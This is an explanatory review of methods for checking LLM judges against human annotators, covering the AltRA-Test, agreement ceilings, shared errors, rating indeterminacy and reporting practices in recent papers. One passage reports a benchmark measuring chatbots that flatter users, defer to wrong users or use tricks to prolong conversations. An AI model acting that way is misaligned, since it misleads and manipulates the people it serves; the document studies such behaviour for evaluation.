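Five of the study's 20 real datasets have a human alpha below 0.2. They cover preferences between images, videos, web pages or synthetic voices, and ratings of speech quality. On SOMOS, the speech-quality set, human alpha is 0.05 and the margin is 0.095, so a mixed panel could agree less often than chance and still be within the margin. All seven judges that could process audio passed on SOMOS with their best prompts. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a pass at this level is weak evidence, because the human labels may contain no useful signal.

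### Results on 20 datasets

The real datasets include 12 of text, five of images, two of audio and one of video. Omar and colleagues used 300 items from each and tested 18 models, from small open ones with about 3 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. Newer generations of the proprietary models already exist, so the pass counts will go out of date sooner than the differences between tasks.

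The study's default prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Judges given this prompt passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Adding the judge raised alpha in 49 of those 71 and lowered it within the allowed margin in another 12. Four judges failed even though alpha stayed level or rose, because the result was too uncertain.

When each judge used its best prompt, the number of passes rose to 95 (47%). This figure is probably too high, because the study tried up to five prompting methods on the same 300 items and kept the best result. No single method produced more than 83 passes. A researcher who wants to optimise a prompt should do so on separate items and then run the test once.

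Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the test on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, more than any other model. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed on 8 of 17, as did one of the two GPT-5.6 models. The task mattered more than the model, since every judge passed on CEBaB, the restaurant ratings, and none passed on persuasiveness, the severity of hate speech, the intensity of loneliness or the quality of image captions.

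Nine datasets had enough information to run the Alternative Annotator Test too. In this comparison, each judge used its best prompt and the earlier test had an epsilon of 0.1:

| Dataset and task | Human alpha | Judges | Passed AltRA-Test | Passed Alternative Annotator Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness: intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Flickr8k-Expert: caption quality | 0.87 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
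| CEBaB: restaurant star ratings | 0.72 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ConvAbuse: severity of abuse | 0.71 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| SummEval: quality of summaries | 0.60 | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| 10k-Prompts: quality of prompts | 0.37 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| DICES-350: conversational safety | 0.20 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| EPIC: irony | 0.20 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| SOMOS: speech quality | 0.05 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The totals are almost the same, 44 and 42, but the tests disagree on 26 of the 94 judges. On EPIC, the Alternative Annotator Test probably had little power, because different people labelled different items. On Flickr8k-Expert, the AltRA-Test is very strict. The human alpha of 0.87 gives a margin of 0.013, and one GPT-5.6 model failed although its mixed panel had an alpha of 0.86. A reader who saw only "fail" might think this judge was far worse than people.

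### A real check with true labels

One of the 20 datasets has labels that can serve as true answers. CIFAR-10 contains photographs, each 32 pixels wide, in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues had 2,571 crowdworkers each sort 200 of the 10,000 test images, which gave about 51 human labels per image. These human labels make up CIFAR-10H, and the original CIFAR-10 labels serve as the answer key.

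On the 300 images in the study, the average person was right 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues compared this with the accuracy of 45 combinations of model and prompt:

| | Passed the AltRA-Test | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least as accurate as the average person | 8 | 1 |
| Less accurate | 0 | 36 |

The test agreed with the answer key in 44 of 45 cases, but most of the cases were easy. Human alpha was 0.88, so a mixed panel needed more than 0.868. Only the three Gemini models reached that level, and no other model exceeded 0.84 with any prompt. The 45 cases also come from only ten models, so they are far from independent.

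The answer key has a few mistakes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) shows CIFAR-10 images whose official label contradicts the human labels and looks wrong. A handful of these errors could change the result in a close case, but they couldn't explain the gap between the Gemini models and the rest.

A bigger limitation is that both the photograph task and the simulations assume each item has one correct label. People can nearly always tell whether a photograph shows a cat, and the simulations similarly give each item a true label that most annotators usually find. They can't show whether the test works for questions like "is this reply stigmatising?", where careful people may disagree for good reasons. They also can't show how often real judges share people's mistakes, which can't be measured by comparison with human labels alone.

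### One verdict for several groups

Omar and colleagues simulated one kind of principled disagreement, in which two groups of annotators each had their own true label for every item. The larger group had five to nine of the ten annotators. A judge that followed this group passed often, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it made fewer errors than the human annotators. A pass therefore shows that a judge fits the pool as a whole, but the judge may still ignore a minority completely.

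When the annotators' backgrounds are known, the remedy is to run the test separately within each group. The paper does this on DICES-350, where the raters form 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when tested against the whole pool of raters, but only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, also passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and the fourth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, failed among Latinx raters and two other groups.

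It would be easy to conclude that these three models misjudge what Latinx people consider unsafe. However, every one of the failures was narrow, and the groups also differ in how strict the test is:

| Group | Raters | Raters flagged for poor work | Human alpha | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.083 |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.076 |
| Latinx | 22 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.082 |
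| White | 30 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.086 |

Latinx raters agreed with each other most, so they had the smallest margin. One possible reason is that none of them were among the 19 raters, out of 123, that Aroyo and colleagues flagged and removed from their own analysis (third column). Those raters were removed for reasons such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Omar and colleagues used all 123, so careless raters may have lowered the standard in every racial group except the Latinx group, where the models failed. This can't be the whole explanation, since Black raters had nearly the same alpha even though six of them were flagged. Repeating the test with the remaining 104 raters would show how much the flagged raters affected the result.

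Some of the passes are also doubtful, because human alpha was below the recommended floor of 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups. Among white raters it was 0.14, barely above the level at which guessing would fall within the margin. Passing in all 13 groups is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. It also depends partly on luck, because a judge close to the limit has 13 chances to fall below it.

Even the result for the whole pool depends on panel size. When Omar and colleagues raised it from three labels to ten, three more judges passed on DICES-350. Larger panels give a steadier estimate because they use more of the 123 labels on each conversation.

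*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), an earlier study of the same 350 conversations, found that GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the average rating, against 0.51 for the median annotator. Movva and colleagues also looked for differences in how well GPT-4 matched ten groups defined by race and gender, but concluded that settling the question would take a larger dataset. They were more cautious about group differences than the AltRA-Test study, and the same caution applies to its narrow failures.

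## When a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

Han and colleagues put four judges in their top category because those judges agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. Simple arithmetic shows that this can happen, although many researchers have treated human agreement as a ceiling, which would make such a result impossible or at least suspicious. A slightly longer calculation shows that a judge can exceed the human baseline while making more mistakes than the annotators, so the result doesn't prove that a judge is better than people.

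### Human agreement is not a ceiling

Suppose annotators label answers "yes" or "no", and both labels are equally common. Each annotator is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Like the equally accurate observers in the earlier discussion of kappa, two such annotators agree on 82% of items and have a kappa of 0.64. A more accurate judge does better:

| Rater compared with one annotator | Raw agreement | Kappa |
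|---|---|---|
| Another annotator, 90% accurate | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Judge, 95% accurate | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Judge, always correct | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Two annotators disagree whenever either of them slips. A perfect judge disagrees with an annotator only when the annotator slips.

The true limit here is the square root of the human kappa, √0.64 = 0.80. Correlations follow the same rule. Cumlin's *Rho-Perfect* (2026) defines the ceiling as the correlation between a perfect predictor and human ratings, and shows that its square estimates the correlation between two runs of the same rating study. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives a limit for predicting average ratings, equivalent to the √R of classical test theory. With a human kappa of 0.80, a judge could reach almost 0.90, and the best judge in Han and colleagues' benchmark reached 0.813.

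The belief in a ceiling was nonetheless common. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers on language processing that state it. None of the six cited a source for it, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find one. Boguslav and Cohen did find six other papers describing 20 systems that had exceeded the agreement between annotators. One system detected lies in recordings of trials, a task on which people's kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20.

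These counterexamples are imperfect because most of the papers measured systems with F1, which combines the share of flagged items that were correct with the share of correct items that were flagged. F1 equals kappa only when chance agreement is close to zero, which is roughly true for marking names in a text but not for sorting testimony into true and false.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by using the same measure for both comparisons in a simulation. Each item had a number, x. The higher x was, the more likely an annotator was to say "yes", and near zero the choice was almost a coin toss. Two annotators both labelled the same 100 test items, and each labelled half of the 1,000 training items. A model trained on the training labels had an average kappa of 0.35 with the annotators, compared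 with 0.16 between the two annotators.

The model could hardly have done better, because the best possible rule in this simulation, saying "yes" whenever x is above zero, also has an expected kappa of about 0.35 with an annotator. The square root of 0.16 gives a higher limit, 0.40, but a judge can reach it only if every item is equally hard for people.

Richie and colleagues then tried 54 combinations of settings, and the model beat human agreement in 46. In all eight exceptions, the model lacked some of the information the annotators used, and in seven its labels were also noisy. The model's advantage was larger when the annotators differed systematically, for instance when one said "yes" more readily than the other. It learned a compromise between them, so it was closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

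Unlike most LLM judges, these models learned from the annotators' own labels, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on how a judge learned the task. Training on those labels does add another explanation for a high score. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns that a classifier which outperforms a realistic model of a person may have learned noise in the dataset.

### The real limit is hard to estimate

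How often a system can predict the label of a randomly chosen annotator does have a strict limit. If 80% of people would call a text joyful, any prediction about that text is wrong at least 20% of the time. But estimating this minimum error rate takes many labels per text. Three annotators would all give the same label to such a text 52% of the time, making it look as if nobody disagreed. On average, the minority's share among three labels would be 16% instead of 20%.

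*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studied this problem on GoEmotions, a set of short texts with about 3.4 annotators each. Estimating the minimum error from the same labels used to score a classifier can make the classifier look superhuman, because the estimate fits the noise in those labels. Inoshita therefore split each text's annotators into two groups, estimated the minimum error from one group's labels, and scored the classifier against the other's.

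The estimates still depended heavily on the statistical method. With seven emotion categories, the estimated minimum error ranged from 26% to 39% before correction for annotator noise. A public classifier's error was 39%, so it could have had room to improve by as much as 13 points or no room at all. Across all the methods, the estimated share of the classifier's error that was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%.

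A score above 100% of the limit is impossible, so Inoshita treats one as a sign that the estimated limit is wrong, that test labels have leaked into training, or that the scoring doesn't match the limit. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is unavoidable. Treating a score above the limit as a sign of error is sensible for judges too, but only when the limit is one that no judge can exceed. Ordinary human–human agreement is not such a limit, because a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other.

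### How shared mistakes raise agreement

The first calculation assumed independent errors. Now suppose that 20% of items are misleading. Annotators are right 90% of the time on ordinary items but only 30% on misleading ones. On any given item, one annotator's choice still doesn't affect another's.

| Rater | Accuracy | Raw agreement with an annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 78% | 0.772 |
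| Judge that is always correct | 100% | 0.780 |
| Judge that is wrong on every misleading item and right on the rest | 80% | 0.860 |
| Judge that is wrong on every misleading item and on 10% of the rest | 72% | 0.796 |

The always-correct judge scores barely above the human baseline. The judge that makes the common mistake every time scores well above it, although it is wrong on one item in five. The judge in the last row is less accurate than the annotators, yet it scores higher than both the human baseline and the always-correct judge.

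If 25% of items were misleading, the always-correct judge would agree with an annotator on 75% of items, and two annotators would agree with each other on 76%. The judge would then fall below the human baseline despite never making a mistake.

Adding annotators doesn't solve the problem. With a large panel, the majority label is correct on nearly all the ordinary items and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones. The always-correct judge agrees with that majority on about 80% of items, while a typical annotator agrees with it on 86%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that a model's accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on its accuracy against the unseen true labels, but this can't hold when people and the model share mistakes. For example, the judge in the third row of the table would agree with the majority on almost 100% of items but be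 right on only 80%.

In general, the judge that agrees most often with individual annotators is the one that always gives the label most people would choose, even when that label is wrong. LLMs learn from human writing, so they probably share some of people's mistakes.

Human ratings can also be consistent without measuring what a researcher needs. Crowdworkers rated SummEval's summaries consistently, but Narayanan detected no information in their ratings about which of 16 systems had written a summary. The system explained about 1% of the variation in their average ratings, no more than expected by chance, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. A judge that correlated with the crowdworkers at 0.70 would beat their human baseline of 0.62 but might be useless for choosing the best system.

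### Less noise or lost nuance?

A super-consistent score has two common interpretations. The favourable one is that the judge is less noisy than people, who get tired, misread answers and apply a rubric unevenly. The other is that the judge always gives the most popular answer and so drops reasonable minority views. With only three annotators, the score could also be due to luck.

Agreement alone can't distinguish between these interpretations. If both labels were defensible on the "misleading" items in the previous table, and 70% of people preferred one of them, the judge in the third row would make no mistakes. Its agreement with people would still be 0.860, compared with 0.772 between people.

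Independently verified answers are the best evidence where they exist. A researcher can run a program to see whether it works, or look up a date given in an answer. If the judge is less noisy than the annotators, it should be right more often, as the best models were on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

When there is no such check, experts can re-examine items without knowing who gave which label. In the example with misleading questions, the majority of three annotators is wrong on 18% of items, and all three agree on 39% of those. Experts who saw only disputed items would miss these unanimous errors, so they should also check a random sample of undisputed items, which would reveal some of them.

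Repeated labels from the same person help distinguish noise from opinion. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates the two by estimating how consistent annotators are with themselves. If someone calls a joke offensive in March and harmless in April, the difference is probably noise. But when two people disagree with each other and each gives their own answer again the second time, a judge that sides with one of them hasn't removed any noise.

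Inoshita's results suggest that noise can account for much of the disagreement on subjective tasks. For irony, the estimated minimum error fell from 21% to 26% with the raw labels to as low as 14% after a correction for noise. However, the correction assumes that each annotator sometimes ignores the text and answers at random, so it could treat someone with a consistent but unusual sense of irony as noisy.

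The remaining evidence comes from the full distribution of human labels. If 30% of people find a reply offensive, a single label from a judge can't show that. The judge has to label the item repeatedly or estimate the percentage of people who would choose each label, so a researcher can compare its distribution with the human one.

### Results split by human disagreement

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, argue that an overall agreement score hides where a judge fails. In MNLI, one of their datasets, five people labelled each pair of sentences according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet (now an old model), labelled each pair 20 times. The alphas in the third column measure agreement between the judge's most common label and the human majority label.

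| Items | Alpha between people | Alpha, judge and majority | Judge matches majority | Alpha, judge with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% | 0.96 |
| All five people agree (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% | 0.97 |
| Four of five agree (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% | 0.95 |
| Three or fewer agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% | 0.93 |

The judge seems to match people overall, but it falls far behind when people are unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues therefore call the overall match an illusion that comes from the uncertain items. They demonstrate the effect with a labeller that guesses at random. If two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, a random third answer has to match one of them, so guessing appears to beat people on those items.

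The unanimous items exaggerate the judge's weakness, though, because human alpha is 1.00 there only by selection.

The published percentages allow a fairer comparison. If we pick four of the five annotators at random and keep only the items on which those four agree, we keep all the unanimous items and a fifth of those with one dissenter, or about 63% of MNLI. The remaining person agrees with the four on 92% of these items, and the judge agrees with them on 88%. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the figures are 91% and 80%. The judge is therefore worse than a person on clear items, but the gap on MNLI is about 4 points, not 11.

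Splitting the data is still useful because it identifies specific items worth reading. When a judge contradicts five people who all agree, either the judge or all five people have made a mistake. Elangovan and colleagues point out that such cases could reveal serious faults in a medical system.

The last column of the table shows that the judge almost always repeated its own answer on the items that divided people most, so sampling it 20 times didn't reproduce the range of human answers. Using the judge may therefore lose nuance, but one person asked 20 times might not reproduce that range either. This suggests that one judge can replace one annotator's opinion but not a panel's.

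For ratings of quality, Elangovan and colleagues propose grouping items by their median human rating, pooling the human ratings and the judge's ratings separately within each group, and calculating how far apart the two distributions are. Zero means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. Pooling makes this measure usable with only three ratings per item, but it can hide errors on individual items.

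The same grouping makes it easy to see when a judge misses nuance. When Mistral Large 2 rated the coherence of SummEval summaries, its alpha with the experts' median was 0.49, not far below the 0.55 between experts. But it never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, while the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

### Items with more than one acceptable rating

Sometimes one person would accept more than one label, as when a comment is toxic on one reading of the guidelines and harmless on another. Most studies still make annotators choose a single label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this forced choice and recommends asking annotators to mark every label they consider reasonable.

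The difference matters because very different opinions can produce the same forced choices. In this invented example, people who accept both labels choose between them at random:

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Choose "toxic" if forced | Consider "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Comment 2 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 30% | 60% |

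If a platform removes comments when at least half of people think "toxic" is a reasonable label, it should remove only the second comment. A judge tested on forced choices could match the human percentages on both comments and still give the platform the wrong answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal the underlying opinions unless the task has a label for every case, such as "maybe" for comments that could be either.

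They tested nine commercial LLMs on 11 tasks. Judges chosen for agreeing with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the study's method. In an earlier version of the study with eight LLMs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When every reasonable label was counted, Mistral Small ranked first.

These rankings partly depend on assumptions about people. The LLMs answered in both formats, but the human datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other, and they tried a range of values based on the LLMs' answers. The 31% shows how much could go wrong if people resemble LLMs in this respect, not how much has gone wrong in practice.

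The work suggests that super-consistency can also come from how unclear cases are labeled. If most annotators choose "not toxic" when unsure and the judge always does, this shared habit raises the judge's agreement with them. A different instruction for unclear cases could remove the judge's lead over the annotators without changing how well it identifies toxicity. Collecting both kinds of label on a small part of the dataset would help detect this. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete data.

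### One target label or many

The strongest case for treating disagreement as information is when the result will affect everyone who disagrees. A chatbot developer may want to know that 30% of users find a reply insulting, even if the majority label is "fine". A majority vote discards that number, and even a judge that reproduces the majority perfectly can't recover it. Testing the judge separately within each group can show whose views are missing, if the groups are large enough.

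But many decisions need a single label, such as whether a filter should block a reply. Some disagreement is also error, and a judge shouldn't have to imitate an annotator who missed the second half of an answer. And measuring the full range of opinions takes many more labels per item than most studies can afford.

Guerdan and colleagues offer a reasonable compromise by letting the person who uses the judge decide how to resolve unclear cases. A safety team might count a reply as a violation if any reasonable reading makes it one, while a forum that values open debate might require most readers to object. The guidelines should state the chosen rule before labelling starts. It then makes sense to reward a judge for being more consistent than people, as long as someone has checked its labels against evidence beyond those people's votes.

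## How recent studies report human baselines

Papers that use an automated judge usually defend it briefly, with one figure for the judge's agreement with people and another for people's agreement with each other. Five recent studies, four of them already discussed, show how differently researchers choose those two figures. The fifth, *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026), tested image generators that write a short plan before drawing. A vision model scored each image 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matched a reference description.

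| Study | Annotators and items | People with each other | Judge with people | Same kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA*, first check | 3 pairs, 30 responses per pair | Kappa 0.76, pooled over the pairs | 0.71 with individuals | Yes |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, second check | 3 pairs, 180 responses in total | Kappa 0.73, pooled over the pairs | 0.65 with individuals | Yes |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | 5 experts, 135 items for each of three scores | Kappas of 0.76, 0.87 and 0.84, each the average of 10 pairs | 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 with the combined label | No |
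| Xu and colleagues | 4 annotators, 168 images | Weighted kappa 0.53, average of 6 pairs | 0.53 to 0.58 with individuals | Yes |
| | | | 0.73 with the majority | No |
| *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* | 16 managers, 10 responses on four criteria | Rank correlation 0.158, average of 120 pairs | 0.715 with the managers' mean | No |
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | 9 annotators, 300 responses | Correlation 0.967, average of 36 pairs | 0.275 and 0.340 with the annotators' mean | No, but it hardly matters |

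A few faults recur in these examples. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it can't show how common any fault is in the wider literature.

### Judges compared with a combined label

Four of the five studies compare the judge with the majority or average of human ratings but compare people with each other in pairs, which favors the judge. The scientific-laws benchmark uses LLM judges for three decisions: whether a formula written from memory matches the published one (memorization), whether a proposed formula obeys known scientific constraints (validity), and how much of a hidden formula a model has recovered (structure). The paper calls judge and human agreement comparable because each judge's kappa is within the experts' range.

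The earlier formula for agreement with a consensus gives a fairer target, which is the expected score of an ordinary sixth expert. The results are approximate because the formula is more accurate for averages than for majority votes.

| Score | Two experts, average | Sixth expert with combined label, estimated | Judge with combined label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |
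| Validity | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.82 ± 0.05 |
| Structure | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 ± 0.05 |

All three judges now look somewhat worse than an ordinary expert. The evidence is clearest for validity, where the experts made 892 separate checks on the 135 submissions. For memorization, the judge's interval is wide enough to include the expert level.

The kappas also depend on how the researchers chose the items. They took 15 from each of nine models, spread evenly over the scores the judge had given. This tests the judge on rare and borderline cases, but the researchers acknowledge that agreement could be different on the benchmark's usual mix.

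The study of managers draws a stronger conclusion from a larger mismatch. It says that the judge agrees with the managers' combined opinion more consistently than any single expert agrees with another. But agreement between pairs of managers in the same study reaches 0.88, well above the judge's 0.715. By the earlier estimate, the judge would still beat a typical manager on a fair comparison.

Xu and colleagues report the judge's agreement with both the majority and individual annotators. In the main text, they point out that the judge's agreement with the majority, 0.73, is higher than the agreement between any two annotators. In the appendix, they compare like with like: the judge's average agreement with individual annotators is 0.56, and the annotators' average agreement with each other is 0.53. The judge's lead is then about 0.03, compared with 0.20 when its agreement with the majority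 is used. They also report that the judge's scores correlated at 0.70 with the mean of all four annotators, while each annotator correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the mean of the other three. That comparison is nearly fair, and it supports the claim that the judge is about as good as another annotator.

The mismatch hardly matters in the study with nine annotators, who agreed almost perfectly, because the judges' errors were too large for human disagreement to explain. The two judges, the small models Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, correlated weakly with people on every version of the comparison. They also scored too high, by an average of 23 and 10 points respectively on a scale from 0 to 100.

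### Small gaps in percentages

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) asks experts to choose between pieces of professional work, such as reports and spreadsheets, made by people and by AI systems. Its automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The two figures are comparable because both compare one grader with one person.

Guessing would get about half of such choices right, so the five-point gap is more significant than it sounds. The experts score 21 points above 50% and the grader scores 16 points above it, which is about three quarters of the experts' margin.

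The judges in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), a test of judgment about AI safety research, look much worse by the same calculation. Given two research proposals, the best model matched the experts' preference 60% of the time and people an estimated 77%, which are 10 and 27 points above guessing. With 92 pairs of proposals, the model's figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. The figure is also probably too high, because it is the best result among several models.

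OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) instead places its grader among individual physicians. The grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether a chatbot's answer to a health question meets a criterion, and OpenAI scored both the grader and each physician by their agreement with other physicians' decisions. The grader did better than the average physician in five of seven themes. This method shows whether the judge would be unusual for a person, as a z-score is meant to, without dividing by a standard deviation. It requires many physicians, each grading enough answers to make their position meaningful.

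### One pooled figure for nine requirements

*EUDAIMONIA* compares like with like, but its first check had only 90 responses for a benchmark with nine separate requirements. The researchers therefore ran a second one with 20 responses for each requirement. They also tested two other judges on the same responses. The table gives raw agreement for four of the requirements and the total:

| Requirement: the model should not... | Two annotators | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
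|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express emotions of its own | 85% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Defer to users who are wrong | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Flatter the user | 90% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| Use tricks to prolong the conversation | 95% | 82.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| All nine requirements | 86.7% | 82.2% | 71.7% | 79.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6, the benchmark's main judge, has a total that looks close to the human figure, but on flattery it is 20 percentage points below the human figure. Since every label was a yes or a no, the percentages imply that the two annotators agreed on 18 of the 20 flattery responses and that the judge contradicted both of them on 5 of those 18.

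*EUDAIMONIA* concludes that flattery is the hardest requirement to automate. That may be true, but with only 20 responses, the 95% interval for the judge's gap runs from about 40 points below the human level to roughly equal to it. Flattery is also the worst of nine results, so chance probably exaggerates its gap. Combining the two checks gives a more precise estimate of the overall gap. Across 270 responses, the judge is 3.7 points below the human level, with an interval from 8 points below to 1 point above. These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of responses but not from the choice of annotators.

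The comparison between judges is slightly uneven because the researchers revised the instructions until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading of each requirement, then used the same instructions for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The choice of judge strongly affects estimates of how often chatbots use tricks to prolong a conversation, but it hardly affects how the tested systems rank. GPT-5.4 found such tricks in 79% of the relevant responses, while Claude Opus 4.6 found them in 49%. Yet any two of the three judges ranked the systems in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96.

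### When nearly everything is within one point

Two of the studies also report how often two scores are within one point of each other, which is an easy measure to do well on. In *SciFigQual-Bench*, a constant guess did well on it. Xu and colleagues had a second vision model score all 3,110 images from their main experiment, and its score was within one point of the first model's on 96.8% of them. Their scale is 0, 1 and 2, so two scores are more than one point apart only when one is 0 and the other is 2. The two models gave the same score to 67.4% of the images.

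In the study of managers, the judge was within one point of the human mean for 57.5% of the ratings, which the paper describes as acceptable practical agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. The managers gave an average score of 4.58. That average alone is enough to show that the judge did worse on this measure than a program giving every response a 4, which would have been within one point at least 80% of the time.

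The reason is that the judge scored more harshly than the managers. Its average was 3.53, about a point below theirs. The gap was 1.5 points on whether a response respected the stated constraints, but 0.5 on whether the advice was practical. This affects the study's main result only to a limited extent, because that result compares responses to vague and clarified requests on the same criterion, and the harshness cancels if it is equal for both. But the judge's scores can't show whether the responses were better at being practical than at respecting constraints. The judge scored them about a point higher on practicality, while the managers rated them about equally on both.

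The high human scores also help explain why the managers correlated so weakly with each other. When nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5, small differences in taste can change the order of the responses. The correlation of 0.158 is therefore partly due to these ten responses and doesn't show that managers can't recognise good advice.

### A judge that passed and was still biased

The image study is the most instructive case because Xu and colleagues checked their judge in a second way. To find out what an image generator gains from writing a plan, they replaced the plan with other text, such as a correct description of the object or filler of the same length, and compared the judge's scores for the resulting images.

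In the first check, shown in the table, the judge agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. A statistical test found no sign that the judge favoured any kind of text, but with only 21 images for each kind, the test couldn't have detected a bias smaller than about 0.45 points on the scale from 0 to 2.

For the second check, two annotators scored images for 40 new prompts. Each prompt had four images, made with no plan, with filler, with the generator's own plan and with a correct description. Xu and colleagues then calculated the same differences from the human scores as from the judge's:

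| Comparison | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Filler minus no plan | +0.08 ± 0.10 | −0.10 ± 0.09 |
| Own plan minus no plan | +0.56 ± 0.14 | +0.33 ± 0.15 |
| Correct description minus no plan | +0.59 ± 0.12 | +0.70 ± 0.15 |
| Correct description minus own plan | +0.03 ± 0.11 | +0.38 ± 0.11 |

The margins are standard errors. According to the judge, a correct description produced clearly better images than the generator's own plan, but people saw practically no difference. Xu and colleagues dropped the claim that the description was better and now say only that it works as well as the plan.

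The disagreement in the last row is about 2.2 standard errors, but it is the largest of four, so the judge's bias isn't certain. Dropping the claim was still right, because it depended on the judge and the people who checked it didn't see the effect.

An overall agreement figure could easily miss such a bias, because it combines images made with all kinds of text and most of its variation comes from the difference between good and bad images. A judge can tell good images from bad ones and still be a little too generous to one kind of image. When a study's conclusion is a difference between two conditions, the human check should measure that difference too, preferably on the same prompts.

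### Raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges

Norman and colleagues' study of 21 judges shows how much a reported figure can depend on the choice of measure. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences, the judges' kappas were 34 to 41 percentage points below their raw agreement, with an average gap of 39 points. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, and 10 points on RewardBench.

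Norman and colleagues attribute the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance, but on MT-Bench the gap is too big for chance to explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer better, second answer better, or tie). If the three are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and a raw agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 would require a chance agreement of 0.69.

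The two measures probably cover different items. The raw figure leaves out every pair that the expert called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If so, the judge's raw agreement on all items would be only about 67%, and much of the gap comes from its trouble with ties. On RewardBench, which has no ties and puts the better answer in a random position, chance agreement does explain nearly all the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.956 should give a kappa of 0.91, and the reported value is 0.898.

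Reporting kappa next to raw agreement is still good advice, provided both are calculated on the same items. Interpreting a kappa of 0.5 still requires a human baseline, which could also be low on MT-Bench if experts disagree about ties.

### What conference papers report

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) systematically surveyed 284 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025, all of which used people to evaluate longer texts written by a model. They checked each paper for 20 details that another researcher would need to interpret or repeat the evaluation.

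| What the papers reported | Share or typical value |
|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 77% of papers |
| Number of items | 85% of papers |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% of papers |
| Statistical measures such as confidence | 9% of papers |
| A calculation of how many items were needed | None |
| Median number of annotators, where reported | 3 |
| Median number of items, where reported | 170 |

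The typical paper reported 7 of the 20 details. Mei and colleagues counted a detail as reported if the paper mentioned it at all, so actual reporting is probably worse. Some gaps are harmless. For example, a paper with one annotator has no agreement to report. Among papers with at least two annotators, 51% reported agreement.

About half of the papers also used LLM judges. Mei and colleagues found no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used human ratings to check a judge, even though errors in those ratings affect every score the judge is then trusted to give. They also say this use of human ratings is increasing, but at the one large conference for which they give figures, the share of papers in which people and LLM judges rated the same quality rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025.

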